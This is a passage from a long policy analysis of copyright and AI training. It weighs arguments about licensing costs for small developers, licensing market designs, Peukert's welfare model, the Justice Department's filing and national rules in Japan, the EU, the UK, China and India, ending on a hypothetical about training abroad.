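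### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's version

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has the same worry, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It argues that a duty to license would confine training to companies that already own a great deal of data or can afford to buy it. Training a large model requires billions of works, and a developer has no practical way to find all their owners, let alone bargain with each one. EFF quotes a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, that a handful of companies could distort competition through their control of AI training data.

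*Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) explains why copyright owners are hard to find. No official register lists every work and who owns it. The comments under a local newspaper story belong to the people who wrote them. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and many publishing contracts leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher controls training rights. A large company can hire staff to work through these problems, or use data it already has.

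EFF also objects that some owners don't want to sell at any reasonable price, because they compete with the developer. Getty Images sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion and asked the court to order its destruction. Shortly afterwards, Getty launched a generator trained on its own library. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence and then sued it. A start-up that is refused a licence, as Ross was, can't solve the problem by raising more money.

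EFF's argument is strongest if developers need permission for everything they copy, which no US court has required. If the law ends up requiring payment only for pirated books, or when a product competes with its source, a new developer could still train on much of the open web. But EFF was too optimistic about Ross when it wrote in early 2025 that an appeals court was unlikely to uphold the ruling against the company.

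### Jing's reply: who would sue a small company?

In July 2026, Shishene Jing, who had investigated the AI industry while at the Federal Trade Commission, replied that the acquiescence theory leaves out enforcement. A precedent costs a small company nothing until someone sues the company, wins and collects the money.

Jing thinks copyright owners will rarely sue small AI companies. A training case costs about the same to bring against a four-person start-up as against a company worth $100 billion, since the owner's lawyers must question the engineers and hire a machine-learning expert in either case. But a small AI company usually spends its money on computing, often has no insurance against copyright claims, and may close if it loses, so the owner would win a useful precedent but almost no money. A newspaper that sued a handful of young engineers might also lose public sympathy, as some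 did when they went after bloggers.

The list of defendants fits this account. Jing names OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Stability AI, Midjourney and the music generators Suno and Udio, and notes that nearly all the companies sued have plenty of capital. She finds the same pattern in patent law, where companies that own patents only to enforce them tend to sue firms with cash, even if the cash is unrelated to the alleged infringement. One study found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's cash holdings roughly doubled its odds of being sued.

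A list of lawsuits can't settle the matter, though. Many AI start-ups build on a model that a larger developer trained, so they have done little copying that anyone could sue over. The list also leaves out companies that paid after getting a lawyer's letter, and those that never started because their founders feared a claim.

Jing's argument is also weakest at the frontier. A four-person start-up may be too small for publishers to sue, but it can't afford to train a frontier model. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars for chips might be able to, but it would also be worth suing. Getty sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, even though the company was worth only about a billion dollars when the model became popular, far less than Google. A company of that size can afford some licences, so the danger to it depends on how much of its budget they would take.

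### Ross as a test case

Ross Intelligence was the kind of company that Jing expects copyright owners to leave alone. It had raised £6.6 million in a 2017 funding round, according to Legal Futures. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020. That December, its founders announced that they were closing the company, more than four years before a judge ruled that it had infringed copyright.

In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), the founders wrote that Thomson Reuters's lawsuit had kept them from raising another round of funding and that the company was running out of money. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) reported that the suit had also crippled ROSS's ability to explore a sale. Crowell & Moring's *The San Francisco start-up accuses the media giant of anticompetitive practices* reported that ROSS later filed a countersuit accusing Thomson Reuters of using anticompetitive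 tactics to protect its position.

Jing counts what an owner might gain from a lawsuit in damages, deterrence and publicity, but she leaves out the gain from removing a competitor. In Ross, a case she doesn't discuss, law firms had begun to switch from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw to Ross, so Thomson Reuters stood to profit from removing Ross even if it never collected any damages. Few newspapers compete so directly with a small start-up, but such competition becomes more common as owners like Thomson Reuters and Getty build their own AI products.

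Ross also had insurance that covered its legal costs, so it could keep fighting after it closed. Jing expects any ruling on a licensing market to come from a suit against a large defendant, because suits against small ones end in bankruptcy. Two months after her essay, the first appellate ruling on fair use in AI training came in the suit against Ross, which had been out of business for more than five years. Other small companies saw that the outcome could affect them, and a group of newer legal research firms had supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

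Ross is nevertheless poor evidence for the acquiescence theory. Thomson Reuters sued before large developers had begun signing training licences, so those deals can't have caused the closure. The founders also had an interest in blaming the lawsuit, and start-ups often fail to raise money for other reasons. As Jahner pointed out before the appeal, Ross competed with its source much more directly than the large AI developers do. Ross is a good example of how a lawsuit alone can ruin a small company, whatever the courts decide about fair use.

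### What investors make of the risk

A start-up can suffer from legal risk without going to court. If a judge finds that a licensing market exists, investors may expect a claim against any company that trains without licences, and may invest elsewhere. Jing takes this risk seriously but answers that experienced investors know owners rarely sue companies without money, so they should worry less than theory predicts. She relies more on her expectation that any precedent will come from a suit against a large defendant. But a ruling against a large developer could still worry a start-up's investors, since an owner could cite it against anyone.

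Jing's point about who gets sued applies better to a start-up's early years than to its later ones. Venture investors make most of their money from the few companies that become large or are bought by a large one. A start-up that copied millions of works while it was poor may face claims over that copying once it is rich, or pass those claims on to its buyer. An investor could therefore refuse to invest even while agreeing with Jing that nobody will sue this year.

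It is unclear how often this happens. Jing offers no figures on funding, and Ross is only one company. Investors have put large sums into AI during the lawsuits, which suggests that copyright risk has not driven them away from the industry as a whole. But most of the money has gone to large developers, which can afford both lawyers and licences, so the total is weak evidence about the small companies that never got funded.

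### Exclusive data

Jing rejects the acquiescence theory but concedes that small developers face two dangers. One is an exclusive licence for a large developer to train on a body of work, which she thinks would shut out rivals whatever the courts decide about fair use.

An exclusive deal can keep rivals from training on material that nobody can reach without the owner's help, such as a private archive. It is less effective for public web pages. If training on them is fair use, rivals need no licence, and the owner has no exclusive training rights to sell. A broad fair use ruling would therefore weaken exclusive deals for public pages but not for private archives.

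Jing doesn't name any exclusive training deal. Many licences are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had bought permission only for itself or had also paid to keep others out. She argues that antitrust law already has tools for exclusive deals and should focus on them.

There is better evidence that large companies hold data others can't get, with or without an exclusive licence. Google has spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, according to Carrier and Slater. If the law stops developers from using pirate libraries, a new company would have to scan millions of books itself. Google's and Meta's terms of service also let them train on what people post on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, each of which has more than a billion users. Copyright strengthens these advantages by making the alternatives cost more, but removing the need for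 licences would not give anyone else access to Google's scans.

### Collective bodies and cheap claims

Jing also concedes a danger from collective licences, where one body sells permission on behalf of many owners. Several music and publishing groups are moving towards them. Such a body could send the same demand to hundreds of small companies at little extra cost, which might make suing them worthwhile.

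Some patent owners already send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical letters and settle with small businesses for a few thousand dollars each. Copyright claims over training are harder to standardise, because an owner has to find out what a company copied. A collective body with a large catalogue would find this easier, since almost any big collection of text or music would include some of its members' works.

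The history of internet radio suggests that price could matter as much as lawsuits. Small webcasters were in trouble because the royalty was not adjusted for their low earnings, and they would have owed it even if nobody had sued them. A collective body that charged every AI developer the same large fee would do similar damage, while one that charged a share of revenue might let small companies enter the market. Such a body would also spare them the search for copyright owners that Carrier and Slater describe. Large developers would help set those terms if they negotiated the first deals, as Yahoo did with internet radio.

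## The case that consent and payment are workable

Many creators see no reason why developers, who pay for engineers, chips and electricity, should get books, songs and news reports for free. Creators also want to be able to refuse the use of their work. They see the risk that payment would favour the richest companies as a reason to design the payment carefully. Several scholars have proposed systems that would pay creators and still let small developers train models.

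The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments before publishing its May 2025 report, which described fears on both sides. Some people warn that requiring licenses would throttle AI because no developer could clear the rights to so many works. Others fear that developers will use artists' entire bodies of work against their will to produce competing content. The Office saw merit in some government intervention but preferred to let the licensing market develop, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It suggested considering extended collective licensing for sectors where voluntary licensing proves unworkable, according to AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025). Under that system, a body that represents many owners in a field can also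 license the works of owners who never joined, unless they object.

The Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report came out. The Office had released it only as a "pre-publication version", and according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, it was unclear how much weight the report would carry.

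### Consent, payment and the supply of new work

Consent and payment are different demands. One novelist may not want developers to use her books at any price because she objects to helping a machine write in her place, while another would happily sell a licence if asked. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect both by making developers liable unless they get explicit consent before training, as Jurcys and Fenwick reported in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

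Rights holders often complain that developers expect them to justify their objections, when developers should have to justify using the work. Paul Gerbino, who runs the licensing firm Creative Licensing International, asked in Media Operator's *The Economics of an AI Future Doesn’t Work for Publishers*, "When did fair use become a right, not an affirmative defense?" The New York Times makes an economic argument in its complaint against OpenAI, warning that AI summaries could "obviate the need" for readers to pay for the newspaper and so threaten the money that funds its reporting.

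If that is right, developers also have something to lose, since their future models will need new writing, photographs and music. The best evidence comes from stock photography. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reviews four papers on stock photo platforms. One found that contributors produced 21 percent less on a platform that used their material for training, while output on a comparison platform held steady. Another found that uploads to Unsplash fell by roughly 20 percent and became less varied after the site released images for commercial AI training.

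The effect is large, but image generators replace stock photos unusually easily, so novelists and reporters may react differently. None of the four papers could establish whether contributors resented the unpaid use or expected fewer people to want their pictures. Many Unsplash photographers give their work away, so a small royalty might not bring them back.

The evidence on news is mixed. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, cites industry estimates that publishers are losing $2 billion a year as AI products send them fewer readers. But Peukert cites an early study in which total traffic to American news sites stayed stable relative to traffic in Europe after Google added AI summaries to its American search results. Google had not yet introduced the summaries in Europe.

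### What the signed deals prove

By April 2026, copyright owners and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. The Associated Press signed one of the first in 2023. Perplexity, an AI search company, got articles from more than 200 local newspapers through a single deal with the publisher Gannett. The music generators Suno and Udio, criticised for training on songs without permission, have since settled with Warner Music and signed licences.

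Supporters of licensing conclude that owners will sell and developers can pay. In *Can Licensing Save the Content Economy?* (Hendy and Sullivan, 2026), Sonia Hendy, a creator who founded a licensing company, argues that workable infrastructure already exists and that creators can't wait for perfect policy. Nick Sullivan, an internet standards specialist, is less hopeful in the same piece because he thinks the problem is one of governance, which licensing alone can't fix.

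The deals prove that a market can form between large owners and well-funded developers. They are weaker evidence that a new company could start by paying. Suno copied first and paid once it had grown. One of its investors said that if the company had signed deals with record labels at the beginning, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it", because he thought it needed to build its product without constraints.

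Some publishers also doubt that the money will last. *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026), a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that AI companies can't sustainably be the main buyers of content.

### How each licensing system works

Most existing licences are bilateral deals, in which one owner and one developer negotiate the price, the uses and the length of the contract. This suits a newspaper group with lawyers and millions of articles, but not the rest of the web. A developer that spent $1,000 of staff time on each of a million small websites would spend $1 billion before paying any owner.

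Online marketplaces replace negotiation with a posted price. Software on a publisher's site blocks an AI company's crawler until the company pays. Some marketplaces charge for each page the crawler collects. Others charge when a chatbot uses an article in an answer, and try to estimate how much each source contributed. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch said the marketplace TollBit charged publishers nothing, while its competitor ProRata took 50 percent. A collective representing 99 percent of Denmark's publishers has signed up with ProRata.

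A collective licensing body takes one payment from each developer and divides it among the copyright owners it represents. Radio stations have long paid for music this way, which spares songwriters from tracking who plays their songs. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany already offer licences that cover some uses of AI. Such licences normally cover only members' works, which is why the US Copyright Office raised the idea of extending them to non-members' works.

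A compulsory licence goes further because owners cannot legally refuse it. A public body would set the fee, as the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of judges, already does for certain uses of music. Developers would not have to find the owners, who would claim their share of the fees from a collecting body.

### Radsch on gatekeepers

Radsch's *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) describes three tiers in the market that has formed without such a law. At the top, large developers sign confidential deals with famous publishers, who are the most able to sue. More than a dozen marketplaces and similar services make up the middle tier. At the bottom, local newspapers, publishers in languages other than English and individual writers earn almost nothing from AI.

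Radsch worries most about who will control the marketplaces between publishers and AI companies. Microsoft and Cloudflare, a company that handles about a fifth of the world's internet traffic, have opened their own, and competing start-ups depend on investors and could easily be bought. Publishers face what she calls a double bind. They need licensing income because AI products take away their readers, but they increasingly have to earn it through the companies that make those products. Microsoft, for example, runs a marketplace and also buys content for its own AI systems.

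Licensing deals at the top of the market have not protected publishers' traffic either. Publishers with licences used to get many more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from AI products fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

The same gatekeepers could affect who trains models. A small developer has no staff to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, and it can't promise to cover its customers' copyright losses as Microsoft and Google do. Radsch therefore thinks small developers need marketplaces more than large developers do. A rival that owns the marketplace could set the fees or favour its own models. She bases this fear on what happened in search and online advertising, but gives no example of a marketplace that has shut out a small developer.

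She would prefer a compulsory licence that publishers could opt out of to make their own deals. Until there is one, she wants developers to get explicit consent.

### García's penalty and Peukert's standard terms

The legal scholar Kristelia García also fears that large developers will lock up the best archives. Her remedy, a "compulsory access license", would apply only to owners who sign exclusive deals. Suppose a publisher licenses its archive exclusively to one developer. After about six months, any other developer could train on the archive at a rate set by a body such as the Copyright Royalty Board.

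García would deliberately set that rate somewhat below the efficient market price. Lawyers call this a penalty default, a rule so unattractive that people bargain to avoid it. The publisher could avoid the low rate and keep control of its prices by selling to several developers from the start.

The proposal leaves private bargaining mostly alone, but it would miss some important cases. García's rule would not apply to a flat refusal like the one Ross received, or to a company that trains only its own models on its own archive. Developers might also avoid the rule by asking for early access or large discounts instead of exclusivity. García describes the deal between OpenAI and News Corp as giving OpenAI "privileged access", which may not count as exclusivity.

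Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, proposes replacing most private deals with standard terms. Any qualified developer could buy one blanket licence, on the same conditions as every other, to train on copyrighted web material. A public body would adjust the fee as evidence emerged about which data improves models. Large developers would pay most of the total because they use more data and gain more from it. Small creators who could never have negotiated their own deals would also get paid. Peukert discloses that he belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, two German collecting societies of the kind that would handle the payments.

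### Peukert's model of the four options

In his study for the European Parliament, Peukert built a mathematical model to compare a compulsory licence with the alternatives. It starts with how much users will pay for AI, which he calls *A*:

*A* = σ^γ × *D*ₛ × μ^*m*

*D*ₛ is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The exponent γ measures how much gaps in the data hurt. He sets it at 2.88, so losing 2 percent of works cuts AI's value by nearly 6 percent. The term μ measures freshness. It equals the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1. The exponent *m*, set at 0.5, measures how much freshness matters.

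Suppose there are 1,000 works and 1.5 percent of them go out of date each month, the rate Peukert uses. Creators then need to produce 15 new works a month. If they produce only 12, μ falls to 0.8 and the value of AI drops by about 11 percent.

Developers in the model pay creators a percentage of their sales. A collecting body keeps a tenth of the money for administration, close to the average for the European societies he examined. The rest pays creators to produce more than they otherwise would. Peukert then adds up the gains to users, AI companies and creators, and subtracts the cost of the extra works and the administration. His results for a typical year, based on American survey data, are as follows:

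| Option | Works developers can use | Payment to creators | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | All | Just enough to keep up the supply of new work | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those withdrawn | None | $73.9 billion |

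The compulsory licence ranks first because developers can use every existing work and creators, who are paid, keep producing new ones. An exception gives developers the same existing works but fewer new ones, because creators are not paid. An exception with an opt-out is worse still, since developers also lose some existing works and creators still earn nothing.

Users gain most from the compulsory licence, while creators do much worse than they would in a licensing market. Their royalties come to about $2.2 billion a year, only $3 million more than the extra work costs them. In the licensing market they gain $32.2 billion, mostly at users' expense. Peukert accepts this because he wants to secure future works, not to reward people for old ones. He suggests the licence could cover only future works, so it need not compensate authors whose books developers have already copied. He also rejects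 the complaint that creators would lose their power to negotiate: "Bargaining power is not desirable once we take all stakeholders into account."

The ranking deserves more trust than the dollar figures, which Peukert calls illustrations, not policy advice. His results imply that the best royalty, which he calls "modest", takes about half of AI companies' sales, with about $2.4 billion going to the royalty pool and about $2.3 billion left for the companies. The model leaves out the cost of computing, and a developer that spends most of its revenue on chips could not pay such a royalty. The percentage would fall as the industry's sales grew, but only if new works stayed cheap. Peukert prices a new work at $1.64, based on an estimate for songs, but a novel or a news investigation costs far more.

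He also assumes that AI companies compete almost perfectly on price. He finds that weaker competition or higher administrative costs could push the best royalty close to zero, making the compulsory licence much like a copyright exception.

### When losing content justifies a licence

Frank Fagan, a professor at South Texas College of Law Houston, would intervene much less. In a 2026 article, he argues that most training data needs no special protection, because its producers have other reasons to keep publishing. Professors earn salaries, government agencies have to release data, and people post on forums to help others or to build a reputation.

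He would create a licence only for material that meets three conditions. It must have demonstrable value for training, its producer must be likely to withdraw it if nobody pays, and the cost or difficulty of bargaining must prevent a voluntary deal. The producer could decline the licence and negotiate alone, so the official price would act as a minimum.

Fagan's example is Gearspace, an internet forum where audio engineers have discussed their work for many years. It has enough income for now, but little to fall back on. If its owners blocked crawlers, a model that helps people record music could lose knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. The New York Times has also blocked AI crawlers, but Fagan thinks it did so to get a better deal. The Times has subscribers, lawyers and a strong reputation, and would go on publishing without a special licence.

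Fagan would base the price on the cost of keeping a source like Gearspace open, including hosting and moderation, so it would not have to reflect what each post adds to a model. If working out each producer's share cost too much, the body in charge could hold a lottery, with a few larger prizes in place of millions of tiny payments. He would not offer the licence to everyone, because some currently open websites might close to qualify for a guaranteed payment. If officials can't estimate a reliable price, he would rather they did nothing.

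The first condition is the hardest to apply. Fagan does not specify how much worse a model must perform without certain content for that content to count as valuable. Peukert says policymakers lack reliable evidence on what extra data is worth, and suggests that researchers train models with and without particular kinds of data and compare the results.

Fagan's approach also does little for small developers. A model loses the Times's articles whether the newspaper withdraws them out of need or as a bargaining tactic. Fagan would let the newspaper negotiate, which helps only the developers that can afford its price.

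### Can licensing cover the open web?

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025), law professor Matthew Sag argues that supporters of licensing are wrong to generalize from the signed deals, because licensing works only for owners with clear rights to large collections. A single blog post adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so finding and paying its author costs more than the post is worth.

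The large owners don't have enough text either. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Sag calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce that many. At that rate, the hundred-year archives of a thousand newspapers would supply less than a third of the total.

Sag adds that some deals are really for reliable access to data rather than for copyright permission. Reddit, for example, sells access to its users' posts, though it doesn't own them and so can't sue anyone for copying them. Other deals let a chatbot look up articles while it answers a question, and Sag agrees that there is a plausible case for licensing that use. Radsch objects to treating it separately from training, because a chatbot can't interpret the articles it looks up without prior training.

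Technology might reduce the cost of bargaining. Jurcys and Fenwick imagine software agents that negotiate for millions of creators and developers at once, though they warn that the agents might collude. But even if negotiating cost nothing, a blog post would be worth no more to a developer than it is now.

Collective and compulsory licences answer a large part of Sag's objection. Under a compulsory licence, a developer can use the blog post without finding its author. An extended collective licence would allow the same within a field such as news or photography. The body that collects the money would still have to divide it, and Sag doubts it could do so fairly. A society that licenses music can count how often a song is played, but nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a chatbot's answer. He expects large owners, who already have deals, to collect nearly all the money, and compares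 such a scheme to a tax or the sale of indulgences.

Peukert could accept the comparison with a tax, since he wants to pay for new work, which doesn't require tracing the influence of old work. He also considers tracking individual items unrealistic. But a body that shared $2.2 billion equally among the five billion images in LAION-5B, a public training dataset, would pay only 44 cents per image. To encourage new work, it would have to concentrate the money on active creators or on fields where output is declining, much as Fagan suggests.

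Sag's strongest point is therefore about voluntary licensing, and he says it doesn't settle whether training is fair use. But if courts required individual permission for every work, nobody could lawfully train today's largest models, however much money they had.

### The design that would limit training least

Among the systems that pay creators, a compulsory licence priced as a share of revenue would restrict training the least. At 5 percent, a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue would owe $100,000 a year, and a developer with $20 billion would owe $1 billion. Both could train on the same works without having to find the owners or outbid each other.

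The details could easily make consent and payment unworkable. A large minimum fee would hurt small developers, as the fixed royalty hurt small webcasters. A royalty as high as the one implied by Peukert's figures could stop a start-up from ever covering its computing costs. Lawmakers would also have to decide what to charge developers who give their models away and have no sales. Permission is of little use if the works are behind a paywall, so owners would also have to supply copies on equal terms.

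Radsch's opt-out would help owners who want to refuse or bargain, but the owners of the most valuable archives might leave the system and sell to the highest bidder. Adding García's rule would reopen those archives after six months if the owner had signed an exclusive deal, but not if the owner had sold to three rich developers at a price no one else could afford.

Removing the opt-out would solve that problem by taking away consent. A novelist who objects to training at any price would get a small payment but could not stop the training. A compulsory licence would also remove most of copyright's influence over who builds frontier models, because any developer that paid the fee could train on the same works, however dangerous its model was.

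## The case that national limits shift training abroad

Copyright is national law, but a developer can train a model in one country and sell it almost anywhere. If American courts or lawmakers made developers pay for training data, a company could move the copying to a country that doesn't require payment. If it stayed and paid, it could lose ground to foreign rivals that don't pay. The US government raised the concern about foreign rivals in the New York court in September 2026.

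### The Justice Department's filing

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department gave the court the government's view in the OpenAI litigation, as federal law allows it to do in cases to which the government is not a party. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the federal government had never before taken a position on training in a major AI copyright case.

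The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) starts with national security. It lists military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence, improving drones and recommending targets. It argues that foreign adversaries want the same abilities, so a legal rule that makes it much harder to build AI in the United States helps any adversary without such a rule. It adds that paid licensing would leave American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law".

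They also worry that the fees could reduce competition at home, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them. That could give those companies an "oligopoly on LLM training" (LLMs are large language models). Much of the money would go to old media companies with big archives. EFF had made a similar argument about competition.

These two worries are hard to reconcile. If fees leave training to the richest American developers, the companies whose models probably matter most for security will still be training. Fees threaten the national lead only if they also slow those developers. The Department's lawyers say that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation", but they don't estimate by how much, and they name no developer that has moved or fallen behind because of copyright.

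Most of the filing is a conventional fair use argument that separates training from outputs. The lawyers argue that training shows nothing to the public, so it can't replace an article in the market, and that a judge should assess any infringing output as a separate use. They reject Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory by pointing to Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They say she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published under Chhabria's reasoning. Chhabria would probably reply, as he did to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, that a model works on a far larger scale.

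The Department raises national security under the fourth fair use factor. The Supreme Court has allowed judges to weigh the public benefits of copying against the owner's losses, and the Department counts help for national security officials among those benefits. Sag, who broadly agrees with the filing, would be surprised if a court cited national security in interpreting fair use, though he thinks it could influence judges even if they don't cite it. He also finds the distinction between training and outputs too absolute. If a developer trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels and it reliably produced close imitations, those outputs would be good evidence of why the developer had copied the books.

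Judge Stein is free to ignore the filing, which also leaves a lot undecided. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* notes that the government left open how developers acquire and store works, and what happens when outputs reproduce them. A judge who accepted the whole filing could still have ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library. The Department also takes no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. By contrast, President Trump said in July 2025 of paying for every work that "it's not doable", according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025).

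### What the White House asked Congress to do

In legislative recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House (2026) had stated the same belief more cautiously. The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful but acknowledges that others disagree. It wants the courts to settle the question and asks Congress to do nothing that would affect their decision.

It also suggests that Congress consider a law letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies for payment without breaking antitrust law. The law should not specify when a licence is required. A collective body could then have little to sell, since a developer that can train for free has no reason to buy permission. It might still sell access to paywalled archives or live news, which the Justice Department says publishers can license whatever the courts decide about fair use.

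Two days before the White House published its recommendations, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that generally reflects the administration's priorities but differs on copyright, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### Where training needs permission

Whether strict American rules would help other countries depends on what those countries allow. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, named Japan, Singapore and Israel as places where developers could go to avoid American lawsuits. Hwang is general counsel of the publishing platform Substack, and Levine is a research fellow who works on competition in digital markets.

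| Place | Does commercial training need permission? | Main rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually not | A 2018 amendment allows copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| Singapore | Not if the developer has lawful access to the work | A 2021 law allows copying for computer analysis, and a contract can't remove that right |
| European Union | Only if the owner has opted out, though the scope of the rule is disputed | Text and data mining exceptions from 2019 |
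| United Kingdom | Yes | The existing exception covers only non-commercial research |
| China | On paper, for services offered to the public | 2023 measures require developers to respect intellectual property |
| India | Unsettled | A government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025 |

The copyright exceptions that might draw developers to Japan and Singapore have limits. Japan's exception for data analysis can fail if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and a developer might face that objection if it copied a database sold for training. Singapore's exception requires lawful access, which makes a pirate library a risky source. A developer that moved to either country could use the open web with more confidence but might still have to pay for the best private archives.

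The European Union gives researchers at scientific institutions a broad right to mine copyrighted works, and gives everyone else a right that owners can withdraw by opting out. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts this detailed framework with the general fair use defence in the United States. Lawyers still disagree about whether the mining exceptions, which legislators wrote before chatbots became popular, cover the training of generative models.

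Britain came close to copying the European system. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) reports that the government's consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Of these, 88 percent supported requiring licences in all cases, and 3 percent supported the government's preferred option, an exception with an opt-out. The respondents were not a random sample, and creators had organised a large campaign. But the government dropped its plan in March 2026 and kept the existing law while it gathers more evidence.

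India may differ from all of these. Under the committee's proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained but would owe royalties, and owners could not refuse. If India adopted the plan, a developer that moved there would gain certainty but would still have to pay. The news agency ANI had already sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024, under a copyright statute that does not mention AI training.

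### China's rules and China's practice

Japan and Singapore matter mainly as places where an American company might train its models. The Justice Department's argument about competitors abroad depends heavily on what happens in China, which matters more as a rival than as a place to train.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to respect copyright in their training data, and Kochetkov calls Chinese AI regulations among the most stringent in the world. But the measures apply only to services available to the public in China and don't cover models built for research or industry.

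Enforcement also looks weak. Hwang and Levine note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledged in a paper that it used Anna's Archive, a shadow library, for training text. They think this technically violated the Chinese rules, and conclude that the Communist Party cares more about what models output than about copyright. Sag (2025) argues in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that if the Party came to see copyright as an obstacle to its AI ambitions, the law would change almost at once, very likely with retrospective effect.

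This supports the Department's point about uneven enforcement. American developers also used shadow libraries, but Anthropic paid heavily for doing so. But a broad ruling that training is fair use would not remove this difference, because the Department sets aside the question of how developers acquire books.

China also helps its developers in ways that have little to do with copyright. Hwang and Levine describe government plans to release public datasets, set up exchanges where companies can trade data, and train people to label it. American agencies each have their own rules on access, and many of their records are still on paper. The White House's March recommendations ask Congress to release federal datasets in forms suitable for training, which would narrow this gap without taking anything from authors.

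### Getty, GEMA and whether a model is a copy

In November 2025, courts in Britain and Germany ruled a week apart on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The answer largely determines whether developers can avoid a strict national law, because a developer can train a model in a permissive country and then import it if it contains no copies. If the model does contain copies, copyright owners may be able to sue wherever it is distributed.

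Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training because it couldn't prove that any of the relevant copying took place in the United Kingdom, according to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, arguing that Stability had in effect imported one by letting people in Britain download the model's weights.

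Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument on November 4. She accepted that something intangible, such as a downloaded file, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works", as quoted in DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025). Its weights are numbers that result from training, and using copies to make something does not make that thing a copy. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over some of the images the model generated.

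The finding was about Getty's pictures, but the same model seems to contain a few others, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz.

Germany's GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had better evidence of copying. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT repeated in response to simple prompts. On November 11 a regional court in Munich held that the models' weights contained the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. The judges thought the mining exception covered the copies a developer makes to analyse a work, but not a copy that stays in the finished model. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

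The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the model in the Munich case reproduced the songs, while Getty did not show in London that the model stored its pictures. The German approach still leaves developers some freedom to train abroad, since it applies only to works the model has memorised. A developer could reduce memorisation by removing repeated copies of a work from the training data, and wouldn't have to license everything else.

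University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from Getty's initial defeat that companies can train outside the country and British copyright law will not reach them. Getty asked the Court of Appeal in 2026 to reverse that ruling, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even a win would not settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, since Getty dropped that claim. But if the court accepts that a model can be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, training abroad will no longer protect a company that wants British customers.

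The EU's highest court is considering a related case, in which the Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over the alleged use of its articles to train Gemini and over the chatbot's answers. A Hungarian court referred questions about press publishers' rights and the mining exception, and an adviser to the EU court was due to give an opinion on September 3, 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. The court often follows its advisers' opinions but doesn't have to.

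### Training in another country

Suppose a court in California ruled that developers need a licence for every book they train on. A company there could set up a subsidiary in Japan to collect and filter the books there, and rent a Japanese data centre for the training. Its engineers could monitor the run from California. After the run, the company would copy the weights back to the United States and sell access to the model.

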